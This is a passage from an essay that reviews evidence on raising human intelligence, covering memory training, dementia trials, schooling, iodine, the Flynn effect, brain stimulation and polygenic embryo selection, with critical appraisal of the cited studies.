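The estimate of zero is less certain for healthy adults, the group most relevant here. In studies with active controls, working-memory training improved their performance on other tasks by 0.09, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.17. The correction reduced this to −0.01, but that estimate is so imprecise that a gain of 2 IQ points remains possible. The data also come mostly from short programs, so they don't justify Sala and colleagues' claim that the lack of far transfer is an invariant of human cognition. Years of schooling, the subject of the next section, involve much more training.

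Older adults might seem a better prospect, because decline leaves them with something to recover. In a separate meta-analysis of 43 studies and 2,140 people, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Working memory training does not enhance older adults' cognitive skills*, measured how the benefit shrinks with distance from the training:

- On the trained tasks, people gained 0.877 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 81st.
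- On other memory tasks, they gained 0.274, which would move the same person to the 61st.
- On everything else, they gained 0.121, which would move the person to the 55th. In studies with active controls, this last gain was −0.008.

### Why the gains stay narrow

People can improve at a memory task without improving their memory in general. Someone who practices memorizing digits might learn to group them into familiar dates, so that 1, 9, 4, 5 becomes the single item 1945. They can then recall far more digits, but the trick doesn't help them recall colors or faces. A dual n-back player likewise learns a rhythm for repeating the last few letters and dropping the oldest one, a skill that few other activities require.

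The psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth proposed in 1901 that skills transfer between two tasks to the extent that the tasks share elements. Research on Cogmed, a commercial program of working-memory exercises, fits their theory well. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) pooled 50 studies with 3,059 participants. Participants improved most on memory tests that resembled the exercises and less on other memory tests. Their gains on tests of attention, intelligence, language and mathematics were close to zero.

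The gains on other memory tests may not mean that working memory itself has grown. If working memory and reasoning have a correlation of 0.5, entirely because working memory limits reasoning, then a real gain of 0.24 in working memory, the average in studies with active controls, should raise reasoning by 0.12. When Sala and colleagues pooled all the working-memory studies with active controls, the gain on far-transfer tasks was only 0.03, with an interval of −0.02 to 0.07. Either people had mostly learned how to do memory tests, as Sala and colleagues believe, or working memory limits reasoning less than the correlation suggests, and both explanations weaken the hope of raising intelligence this way.

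In *Up, down, and all around?*, Rennie and Astle (2025) trained 168 adults online for 12 sessions to test how much two tasks must have in common for training on one to improve the other. In the main tasks, several colored arrows appeared for 0.6 seconds and vanished. A second later, one of them came back with its angle and color slightly changed. One group judged which way the color had shifted around a color wheel, another judged which way the arrow had turned, and a third judged both. The displays, timing and response keys were otherwise almost identical. An active control group practiced memorizing digits instead.

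The table shows how each group's accuracy and speed compared with the control group's after training.

| Training | Accuracy on color | Accuracy on rotation | Speed on color | Speed on rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | +6.2 points | −0.2 points | 184 ms faster | 38 ms faster |
| Rotation | −2.0 points | +2.5 points | 197 ms faster | 314 ms faster |
| Both | +2.4 points | +2.1 points | 226 ms faster | 225 ms faster |

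Rennie and Astle had predicted some transfer between color and rotation, partly because an earlier experiment had found it. They found none in accuracy, even though the two tasks differed only in which feature of the same arrow people judged. People who trained on both features improved on both, as the theory of common elements would predict.

Gains in speed transferred more widely, perhaps because everyone got used to the display and the keys. But people who trained on rotation answered the color questions faster and less accurately, so some of them may have been rushing. The loss of accuracy may also be due to chance, because the statistical analysis treated each person's results under six test conditions as if they came from six people. This error is similar to the one Citherlet found in the creatine research.

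### Researchers who still expect far transfer

Some papers do report evidence of far transfer. *Working Memory Training in Schizophrenia and Healthy Populations*, a 2014 review, concludes that several studies support both near and far transfer from dual n-back in healthy people. *How to build better memory training games* lists gains in memory for events and in fluid reasoning, and suggests that results vary because studies use different schedules, tests and participants. It also cites evidence that people who train more, or who get further in the game, gain more in fluid intelligence.

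The link between progress in the training game and gains on the test is weak evidence of transfer, because a motivated person will probably improve at both. The possibility that training helps only some people is harder to dismiss, since an average effect near zero could hide real gains among them. To show that it does, researchers would have to predict who will benefit and then confirm the prediction in a new trial with active controls.

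Tao, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much larger benefit in *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children*. They studied 89 Chinese schoolchildren, most about nine years old. One group played working-memory games for 40 minutes on each of six school days, an active control group solved sliding-block puzzles, and a third group had ordinary lessons. On a 38-question arithmetic test, the memory group answered about 7.5 more questions correctly than before, while the other two groups did not improve. Tao and colleagues put the gain at 0.65 standard deviations. All three groups got better at estimating answers, with no significant difference between them.

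Tao and colleagues suggest that exact calculation benefited because, unlike estimation, it requires people to hold intermediate results in mind. If they are right, even this favorable result depends on overlap between the training and the test.

However, four hours of games are unlikely to have improved arithmetic this much. The children's scores before and after training correlated at only 0.38 on the arithmetic test, 0.24 and 0.12 on the two working-memory tests, and 0.03 on the estimation test. Abilities don't normally change that much in so short a time, so the scores probably depended heavily on effort or luck on the day. The puzzles also went back to the easiest level every morning, which may have left the control group less motivated. Nobody tested the children again later, so it is unclear whether the gain lasted.

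### Twenty years of the ACTIVE trial

The most impressive result for cognitive training comes from ACTIVE, an American trial that recruited 2,802 people aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999. It randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed, or to a control group with no training. Each course had up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes. The speed group practiced finding and identifying objects that appeared on a screen for shorter and shorter times. A random subset of those who completed at least eight sessions also received booster sessions about one and three years later.

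*Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used insurance records to follow 2,021 of these people. Over 20 years, 49% of the control group were diagnosed with dementia, compared with 40% of those who had speed training and boosters. After adjustment for differences such as age and health, the hazard ratio was 0.75 (confidence interval 0.59 to 0.95). At any given time, people in the booster group who had not yet been diagnosed were therefore about 25% less likely to receive a diagnosis than their counterparts in the control group. *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia*, a summary by the NIH, which funded the research, notes that no other subgroup benefited.

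A placebo effect is less likely to explain this result than a result based on test scores, because doctors outside the trial made the diagnoses over two decades. But the result is fragile, because the speed group as a whole had a hazard ratio of 0.87, which was not significantly different from 1, and speed training without boosters made no difference.

The comparison with the control group is also biased in favor of the boosters, because only people who had attended reliably could receive them. A fairer comparison, with reliable attenders in the speed group who were not chosen for boosters, gives a hazard ratio of 0.81, with an interval of 0.66 to 1.00, so the benefit is borderline. With three kinds of training, each with and without boosters, one apparent success could easily arise by chance. The booster analysis was also missing from the study's preregistration, a public plan that researchers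 file in advance. Coe and colleagues call this an oversight and point out that boosters were part of the trial from the start.

Supporters of speed training also cite benefits in daily life. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels*, a paper on a trial of the commercial program that now includes the exercise, argues that the benefits extend beyond the trained task and mentions a 48% reduction in at-fault car crashes. This could be near transfer with great practical value, since driving, like the exercise, requires people to notice things quickly while attending to something else.

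Even if the dementia result holds up, developing dementia at 85 instead of 82 means keeping a normal ability for longer, which is extremely valuable but is not cognitive enhancement. On cognitive tests, the trial's evidence of improvement follows the usual pattern. Right after training, 87% of the speed group had improved reliably on tests of speed, and 74% of the reasoning group on tests of reasoning. Ten years later, both groups still had an advantage on tests of the skill they had practiced. Coe and colleagues also cite earlier findings that, after ten years, trained participants reported less difficulty than the control group with everyday tasks, such as shopping and managing money. But participants rated themselves, and the control group had no training, so a placebo effect could explain some of the difference.

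## Schooling, nutrition and the rise in test scores

Schooling raises test scores more than any drug or memory game, and it lasts years rather than the few hours or weeks of a cognitive training program. Correcting a serious nutritional deficiency can raise scores even more for the children who have one. Average scores in many countries also rose by about three IQ points per decade over the 20th century, or two standard deviations in a hundred years. These gains are evidence against the view that nothing can raise human intelligence.

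### What a year of school adds

Well-educated people do better on intelligence tests, but bright children also tend to stay in education longer, so the link alone proves little. An experiment that kept some children out of school would be unethical. Researchers instead look for situations that come close to one, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 28 studies of this kind with more than 600,000 participants. The studies used three designs:

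- Some compared people who had similar scores on an earlier test, usually at about age 12, and then received different amounts of education.
- Some used changes in the law. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but municipalities made the change at different times. Researchers could compare young men from different areas on the intelligence test that Norway gave to military conscripts.
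- Some used the cutoff dates for starting school. If the cutoff is September 1, a child born on August 31 starts a year earlier than a child born the next day. The two are almost exactly the same age, but one has had an extra year of school.

Estimates based on changes in the law take an extra step to calculate, because many pupils would have stayed in school anyway. Suppose a new law adds a year to the minimum schooling, but only 40% of pupils would otherwise have left. Average schooling then rises by 0.4 years. If average IQ rises by 0.8 points, the estimated effect of a full year is 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or 2 points. This assumes that the law affected IQ only by keeping people in school.

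| What the studies compared | IQ points per extra year | After correction for publication bias | Average age at the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with similar earlier scores | 1.2 | 1.1 | 63 |
| People before and after a change in the law | 2.1 | 1.4 | 48 |
| Children on either side of a cutoff date | 5.2 | 4.2 | 10 |

The figure of 5.2 points probably overstates the lasting gain. These children took the tests while still at school, and nearly half of the tests covered material that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood.

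A lasting gain of 1 or 2 points per year of schooling is better supported. The benefit of the legal changes showed no sign of fading. It was about 1.7 points at age 18 and 2.4 at age 71, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the studies that adjusted for earlier scores, the benefit shrank from about 2.2 points at 18 to 0.5 at 83 but was still detectable. No drug or training program has produced a gain in test scores that lasted half a century.

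More recent work suggests that university adds less than these averages imply. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, point out that adjusting for an earlier test score only partly removes the difference between people who go to university and people who don't. Suppose two children both score 110 at age 10, and only one goes to university. A single childhood test is imprecise, and the one who went was probably somewhat more able at 18 than that score suggested. The usual adjustment leaves that difference in the estimated effect of university.

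Eriksson and colleagues reanalyzed data from a large British study with a method that allows for this error and for the crudeness of the numeracy test participants took at age 34. They estimated a gain of 0.4 points per year of higher education, compared with the usual estimate of about 1. At that rate, a four-year degree would add less than 2 points. The first two years also seemed to help somewhat more than later ones. This is one dataset, and numeracy is a narrow measure of intelligence. But of these groups, university students are the most like the healthy, well-nourished adults in the drug trials, and their gain is the smallest.

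Twelve years of school may not add 24 points, even if one year adds 2. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that had tested whether the gains add up, and they suggested that each further year might add less than the one before. The estimates from legal changes also apply only to people who would otherwise have left school as early as they could, who may have had the most to gain.

### General intelligence or specific skills

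As with drugs and training, a gain in general intelligence (*g*) should raise scores on many different tests, especially those that depend most on *g*. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, looked for this pattern in 1,091 Scots. Most had taken an intelligence test in 1947, at age 11, and all were invited to take ten varied tests at about age 70.

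The researchers compared three statistical models. In the first, education raised *g*, which then raised the test scores. In the second, education raised *g* and also improved some specific skills. In the third, which fitted best, education improved specific skills but not *g*. After allowing for intelligence at 11, people with more schooling did better on seven of the ten tests, especially one that involved remembering a story. They did no better at repeating digits backwards, reordering letters and numbers, or remembering a sequence of locations, all of which test working memory.

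This finding is only suggestive. All three models fitted the data well, and in one of the paper's checks the best model did only slightly better than the mixed one. The participants had also chosen how long to stay in education. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not settle the question with their larger collection of studies, because nearly all of those studies reported scores on separate tests instead of estimating *g*.

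Still, the seven tests included completing visual patterns and copying designs with blocks, which schools rarely teach. Memory training has not produced such broad gains in studies with active controls. School probably improves many separate skills, and getting better at many kinds of thinking is a substantial gain even if *g* has not changed.

### Why the gains from preschool fade

Programs for children under five can produce larger gains than a year of school, but those gains seldom last. *Changing priorities in the development of cognitive competence and school learning* summarizes the results of Head Start, a large American program for poor children, and the Abecedarian Project, a small trial with children at risk of falling behind. Children had gained up to 7 or 8 IQ points by the end of the programs, but three years later the gain had fallen to 1 or 2 points.

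Psychologists call this fade-out, and it is common. *Timing Matters* cites a broad meta-analysis in which 45% of the initial effect on cognitive skills persisted after 6 to 12 months and 18% after one to two years. At those rates, a gain of 7 points would shrink to about 3 points and then to little more than 1.

A 2015 meta-analysis by the psychologist John Protzko found that children in programs meant to raise early intelligence lost their advantage after the programs ended, and that this was not because other children caught up once they started school. The meta-analysis covered 39 trials with 7,584 participants. UC Santa Barbara's *The Fadeout Effect* calls it the first quantitative analysis of fade-out across nearly every known attempt to improve early intelligence. Protzko had also helped to build a database of randomized trials that tried to raise intelligence, which *How to Make a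 Young Child Smarter* (Protzko, Aronson and Blair, 2013) describes.

Another explanation is that the programs only taught children how to do the tests. Protzko examined this using data from the Infant Health and Development Program, an American trial with 985 children born early and underweight. The treated group received support from birth to age three. According to Neuroscience News' *Environmental Intervention Can Temporarily Raise General Intelligence*, the program raised general intelligence (*g*) at age three, but no effect remained at five or eight. Gains in general intelligence can therefore fade, not just gains in narrow skills.

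Fade-out is also evidence against a human version of Good's feedback loop. A child who becomes brighter might choose harder books and more demanding friends, which would make the child brighter still. If this effect were strong, gains should persist or grow after a program ends. Protzko concludes that children's intelligence rises in response to greater demands and falls back when those demands stop. In UC Santa Barbara's *Nature Versus Nurture*, Protzko doubts that extra intelligence would lead to living "any differently than I do right now", though nobody has tested this properly in adults.

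This would also help explain why the gains from school last longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that people with more education get more complex jobs, which keep making demands on them for decades.

Preschool can still be worthwhile. *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations*, a Swedish study whose introduction reviews the American trials, notes that the Infant Health and Development Program had protective effects up to age 18. Some researchers also think that cognitive benefits can disappear in middle childhood and return in adolescence, when people develop more complex skills. *Effects of a parenting and unconditional cash transfer intervention on child development* (2026) describes this idea in a follow-up to a trial in Bangladesh. In the original trial, a year of support for parents had improved young children's cognition by 0.42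 standard deviations, or about 6 IQ points. Tests at ages five and eight are too early to rule out such a return.

### Iodine and lead

The thyroid needs iodine to make hormones that guide the growth of a baby's brain. Severe deficiency during pregnancy can cause permanent intellectual disability in the child, and a small amount of iodine, usually added to salt, prevents it.

*The role of nutrition in children's neurocognitive development, from pregnancy through childhood* cites an early meta-analysis of 18 studies, which found a gap of 13.5 IQ points between children with enough iodine and children without. Part of that gap may have other causes, because regions that lack iodine are often poor. To get a better estimate, Bougma, Aboud and colleagues (2013) separated studies by design in *Iodine and Mental Development of Children 5 Years Old and Under*. The average gap ranged from 6.9 to 10.2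 points across designs, and the highest average came from randomized trials in which mothers received iodine. There were only two such trials, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the effect was large in every study design.

Where iodine deficiency is mild, researchers have struggled to find any benefit from supplements. Machamba, Azevedo and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of iodine supplementation in pregnancy on neurocognitive development on offspring*, reviewed four trials and four observational studies and found no significant improvement in children's mental development. *Iodine status and supplementation in pregnancy* calls the meta-analyses inconclusive. One reason is that there are few good trials. The trial that Zhou, Skeaff and colleagues (2015) report in *The effect of iodine supplementation in pregnancy on early childhood neurodevelopment* stopped early. A small benefit remains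 possible, but one of 7 to 10 points looks unlikely.

Iodine can also help older children who lack it. *Diet and the Developing Brain* (2026) reviews four studies of iodine-deficient adolescents. Nonverbal IQ improved in three of them, especially where the deficiency was more severe. In the fourth, the treatment had barely raised the participants' iodine levels. Working memory did not improve in any of the four, and some of the gains in IQ may reflect differences between the groups before treatment.

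Childhood exposure to lead appears to lower IQ. In 2005 Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children from seven long-running studies. They estimated that an increase in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per deciliter lowers IQ by 3.9 points, and that a further increase to 20 lowers it by another 1.9. These estimates are adjusted for differences between families but are observational, since a trial that exposed children to lead would be unethical. In a placebo-controlled trial of 780 young children, Rogan and colleagues reported in 2001 that a drug lowered blood lead but did not improve test scores. Preventing exposure seems to protect intelligence, but treating children afterwards may be too late.

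Such large effects offer little to people without a deficiency. Suppose that iodine deficiency lowers a child's IQ by 8 points. In a town where every child is deficient and the average IQ is 92, iodized salt raises the average to 100. In a country where one child in 20 is deficient, it raises the average by only 0.4 points, because children who already get enough iodine gain nothing. Doubling the dose in the town would not raise the average again, because the children would no longer have a deficiency to correct.

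Iodine and cleaner air repair deficits. They bring people up to the level they would have reached without the deficit, but not beyond it. Caffeine likewise repaired a deficit in exhausted soldiers.

### A century of rising scores

The largest gain was unplanned. In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn showed that later generations scored well above the original average of 100 on older tests. According to Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber*, his data showed that Americans had gained 14 points between 1932 and 1978. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites two large meta-analyses that put this rise, known as the "Flynn effect", at about 3 points per decade over the past century. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* mentions rates of 7 or 8 points per decade in some countries.

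If scores rose by 30 points in a century, the average person of a hundred years ago would score 70 by today's standards, which is about the level at which psychologists consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. But people at the time ran railways and hospitals, so the tests must partly measure something other than the ability to manage everyday life.

The Danish study lists many proposed causes of the rise: education, nutrition, smaller families, less disease, lower blood lead, exposure to technology, greater familiarity with tests, and several genetic explanations. Education is a strong candidate, but it probably can't account for the whole rise. If average schooling rose by four years and each year added 1 or 2 points, scores would rise by 4 to 8 points, well short of the American gain.

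*Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (2026) reports that test score gains in Denmark from the 1950s to the 1980s were especially large among low scorers. This is what one would expect if the main cause was better conditions for disadvantaged children. The researchers who found the pattern linked it to Danish schools' focus on weaker pupils, but better food or health could have produced the same result.

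### Whether general intelligence rose

Norway provides unusually good evidence on this question because its armed forces have used the same test since 1954. The test covers visual patterns, word similarities and mathematical reasoning. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) found that the rise in scores up to 1993 came mainly from the visual patterns part, and the later decline mainly from the other two. They attribute both trends to specific abilities and to changes in how the test works, rather than to general intelligence (*g*).

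Test questions can become harder or easier over time even if people's ability stays the same. If a vocabulary test from 1954 includes words that have since fallen out of use, a young person today may miss them without being any worse at learning words. Visual pattern questions could have become easier if puzzles and diagrams are now more familiar. Researchers therefore check whether people of equal ability from different generations are equally likely to get each part of a test right. If they aren't, comparing their total scores can be misleading.

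*Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a meta-analysis from the University of Vienna, covers more than 3,000 changes in test scores between 1909 and 2025, based on over two million people. The trends ranged from a loss of 1.1 IQ points per decade in some abilities to a gain of 3 in others. This spread does not fit a large rise in *g*, but the researchers also found that the tests often measured slightly different things over time, which makes even the separate trends hard to interpret.

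Other recent studies reached similar conclusions. *Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g in aging populations* (2026) found that the gains among older Europeans between 2005 and 2022 were unrelated to *g*. It also cites several earlier studies in which the abilities most closely tied to *g* had improved the least, and one with a conflicting result. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, by Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, found that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations among different tests weakened. When those correlations weaken, a person's result on one test predicts their other results less well, and a single IQ score becomes a poorer summary.

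The rise in test scores therefore probably reflects real improvements in particular skills, especially abstract reasoning with shapes, rather than a large rise in *g*. These skills may well be useful outside tests, but the Flynn effect does not show that the average person became two standard deviations better at thinking in general.

### The reversal in Norway

In several rich countries, test scores have stopped rising or begun to fall. Some researchers blamed genes, arguing that less intelligent parents were having more children and that improvements in schooling and health had hidden the effect until those improvements stopped.

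The economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), using military test scores for Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. The average score was 99.5 for men born in 1962, 102.3 for those born in 1975 and 99.4 for those born in 1989, according to *Reason* magazine.

The test compares brothers who have the same parents. If the decline came from changes in which families had children, it would appear between different families but not between brothers, because being born after 1975 does not give a younger brother worse genes. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2019) also adjusts for birth order, since later-born children tend to score slightly lower, and for a growing number of men with missing scores. Those men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the true decline was steeper than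 the decline in the raw averages.

After these adjustments, the trends within and between families almost matched:

| Birth years | Change per year within families | Change per year between families |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 to 1975 | +0.20 points | +0.18 points |
| 1975 to 1991 | −0.33 points | −0.34 points |

This is strong evidence that something in the environment caused both the rise and the fall, but the method cannot identify what. Bratsberg and Rogeberg's results are compatible with changes in schooling, media use, nutrition or health. They also fit the findings of Nordmo and colleagues, because an environmental change could easily affect vocabulary and arithmetic without affecting *g*. The Nordic review mentions two possible causes, the use of digital tools for calculations and an outdated vocabulary test.

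The decline extends beyond Norway and those two skills. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) found that German students' scores for reasoning with shapes, the kind of skill that had driven the Norwegian rise, fell by about 5 IQ points per decade between 2012 and 2022. However, Reason cites a review in which Americans kept gaining about 3 points per decade until 2014.

### Shortfalls, ceilings and waiting

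The best-supported of these gains went to people who had lacked adequate nutrition or schooling. Iodine helps children who are deficient in it, and the Danish gains were largest among low scorers. Laws that kept people in school longer raised the scores of those who would otherwise have left early, while university appears to add much less. As these deficits become rarer, fewer people can benefit from correcting them, so average scores should rise more slowly and eventually level off.

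For iodine, this ceiling follows almost directly from the biology. For schooling it is only a reasonable guess, because nobody has measured where the benefit ends. The end of the Flynn effect is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it looks, because a ceiling would explain why scores in Norway stopped rising but not why they then fell. The fall suggests that some of the gains depended on conditions that a country has to maintain, much as a child's gains from preschool depend on continued demands.

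These gains also arrive slowly. A year of full-time schooling adds a point or two. Iodine works best before birth, so a country that adds it to salt today will wait about 20 years for the first adults who benefited from the start. Even if those adults used their extra ability to improve the next generation's food and schools, each round would take another 20 years or more.

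## Brain stimulation and genetic selection

Electrical stimulation acts directly on brain cells, and genetic selection means choosing an embryo by the genes that will shape its brain. These methods, especially the genetic ones, are the nearest human counterparts to changing an AI model's architecture, whereas better schools and nutrition help a brain develop without changing its basic design. Stimulation has produced disappointing results in many experiments, and nobody has tried the more powerful genetic methods.

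### A weak current through the scalp

In transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), a researcher fixes two electrodes to a volunteer's scalp and passes a current of about 0.5 to 2 milliamps between them. Researchers think the current slightly shifts the voltage of the neurons underneath, so that those near the positive electrode fire more readily and those near the negative one less readily. If the current runs for more than about seven minutes, it may also strengthen or weaken connections between neurons, somewhat as learning does. Studies of working memory usually target the prefrontal cortex. The control group wears the electrodes but gets a sham treatment.

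*Quantitative Review Finds No Evidence of Cognitive Effects in Healthy Populations* (Horvath, Forte and Carter, 2015) pooled every cognitive measure that at least two research groups had tested in healthy adults with a comparable setup, including naming pictures, mental arithmetic, remembering word lists and n-back. A single session of transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) had no significant effect in any of the 59 analyses.

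Many of the individual studies reported benefits. Horvath says in IEEE Spectrum's *Brain hackers beware scientist says tDCS has no effect* that 20 studies of working memory "all found something different". One might find better accuracy, another faster reactions and a third greater confidence. These effects disappeared when Horvath combined the studies. Chance could easily produce this pattern. If tDCS does nothing, a study with three independent measures has a 14% chance of finding a significant effect on at least one.

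A critic quoted by BPS Research Digest would have grouped the studies differently and thinks the analysis may have hidden real effects. The objection is reasonable, because some of the 59 analyses may have rested on only a few small studies, which could easily miss a small benefit. If the analyses were independent, about three should have been significant by chance, so finding none suggests that the method was conservative. Horvath, Forte and Carter also accept that the effect may depend on the brain's state at the time.

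Later work has found small benefits when people train during or around the stimulation. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 randomized trials in healthy adults. Everyone trained, and those who received a real current scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on working memory than those who did not (95% interval 0.06 to 0.32). The gain was statistically significant on the tasks people had practiced but not on other memory tasks. The two gains did not differ significantly from each other, so some of the benefit may still transfer to unpracticed tasks. The researchers did not search trial registries or dissertations, where disappointing results often end up, though their check for missing studies found no clear sign of any.

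Results are similar for a related method that uses alternating current at a chosen frequency. *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2023) found small gains across 56 studies. Even if these results are taken at face value, brain stimulation seems to help about as much as a dose of methylphenidate, which raised scores by 0.21. One likely reason the gains are small is that a current through the scalp pushes a whole region of neurons in much the same direction, while learning a skill requires changes to particular connections.

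Implants are more precise, and they have allowed paralyzed people to type and use a computer mouse, but they have not made healthy people better at reasoning. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that nobody understands how the brain encodes knowledge well enough to load it in directly.

### How a polygenic score works

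Genes account for a large part of the variation in IQ, but no common variant of a gene has more than a tiny effect. Geneticists therefore add up the effects of thousands of variants in a polygenic score:

1. They collect DNA and test scores from several hundred thousand people.
2. For each variant, they estimate how much the average test score rises or falls with each copy. A person can have zero, one or two copies.
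3. To score someone new, they multiply the number of copies of each variant by its estimated effect and add up the results.

If three variants have effects of +0.05, +0.03 and −0.04 IQ points per copy, someone with two copies of the first and one of each of the others has a polygenic score of 0.10 + 0.03 − 0.04 = 0.09 points. A real score adds up variants across the genome in the same way.

A variant in the score can predict IQ without affecting the brain, because people inherit DNA in long blocks and the variant may usually come with a nearby one that does. The score is still good enough for choosing between embryos, but not for deciding which genes to edit.

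### Choosing the best of ten embryos

In vitro fertilization (IVF) typically produces about five viable embryos per cycle. A clinic can take a few cells from each embryo, calculate its polygenic score and implant the highest-scoring one. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much this would raise IQ.

They used a score based on 234,569 people, which explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ in a separate group of 919 young Greek men. Since they could not experiment on real embryos, they paired up genomes from this group at random and simulated ten embryos for each of 500 pairs. We can check their answer with some arithmetic:

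1. A score that explains 4.3% of the variance has a correlation of √0.043, or 0.21, with IQ. Its predictions have a standard deviation of 0.21 × 15, or about 3.1 IQ points, across the population.
2. Embryos from the same parents have only half as much genetic variance as the population. Dividing 3.1 by √2 gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points within a family.
3. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain is therefore 2.2 × 1.54, or 3.4 points.

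The simulations gave slightly less, about 3 points over the average embryo. With five embryos the gain was about 2.5 points.

A better score would help. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev uses a study of siblings to estimate that a score built from common variants could explain at most about 14% of the variance in IQ. In 2014, the researchers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made an assumption equivalent to a score that explains 50%. The table applies the same arithmetic to all three figures.

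| Embryos | Gain if the score explains 4.3% | Gain if it explains 14% | Gain if it explains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 points | 4.6 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 6.1 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 5.5 points | 10.0 points | 18.8 points |
| 1,000 | 7.1 points | 12.9 points | 24.3 points |

Extra embryos soon add very little to the gain from selection. Karavani and colleagues say that 1,000 embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain from ten. That figure matches their approximate formula, in which the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of embryos. The more exact calculation in the table gives 2.1 times, which is still a small increase for 100 times as many embryos.

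### Why a real family might gain less

Polygenic scores predict less well within families than between them, because they partly reflect a person's ancestry and the kind of home the parents provide, which siblings share. *Questions and answers on our paper*, from the lab of Karavani's co-author Carmi, adds that the scores work considerably worse in people without European ancestry, and that parents who select for several traits at once gain less on each.

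The chosen embryo may also fail to become a baby. The independent writer Gwern Branwen modeled these losses in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using data from two groups of IVF patients. With the scores available in 2016, the losses reduced the expected gain from about 3 IQ points to between 0.4 and 0.7.

Even when embryo selection raises IQ on average, the result for any one family is uncertain. Karavani and colleagues give an optimistic example in which the score explains 15% of the variance and, together with the parents' IQs, accounts for the entire genetic contribution. The top-scoring of ten embryos from average parents would then have an expected IQ of about 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125. The child would have about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100.

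Height is a more realistic test, because scores for height are much more accurate and researchers can compare them with real adults. Karavani and colleagues studied 28 families with about ten grown children each. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families. In five, the highest-scoring child was shorter than the family average, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*.

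### What companies offer

Companies sell predictions despite these limits. Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up backed by Peter Thiel's investment fund, screens embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts height, eye color and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos.

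That difference is more than four times the gain that Karavani and colleagues found, but it is probably the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten embryos. For parents who would otherwise have implanted an embryo at random, the gain is the difference between the best embryo and the average, which is about half that gap, or 7 points.

Even 7 points looks too high. For the gap to average 14.3 points, the score would have to explain about 19% of the variance in IQ. Gusev put the best score then available at 4.9% and the ceiling at 14%. That ceiling is an estimate that covers only common variants, so a better score is possible, but the company would need strong evidence from siblings to show it has one. If 14.3 points were instead the gain over the average embryo, the score would have to explain about 77% of the variance, which is not believable.

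Komando reports in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup* (2026) that fertility doctors and geneticists have urged caution. Research on disease screening raises similar doubts. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes polygenic embryo screening as experimental and notes that most of the data come from models instead of clinical outcomes. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* (September 2026), which examined scores for breast cancer, advises against using polygenic screening alone in routine care.

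Gusev notes that even the 6 IQ points an ideal score might add are fewer than the 8 points by which one person's results typically differ between two tests taken a month apart.

### Selecting again and again

Shulman and Bostrom were more interested in repeated selection. In their paper's abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), they predict that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years, but that large effects could build up over many generations. On their assumptions, each round of choosing one embryo in ten adds 11.5 points, so ten rounds would add 115 if every round worked as well as the first.

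Ten rounds of embryo selection would take more than two centuries if each generation had to grow up and have children before the next round. "Iterated embryo selection" is a proposed shortcut. A laboratory would turn stem cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, the main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells.

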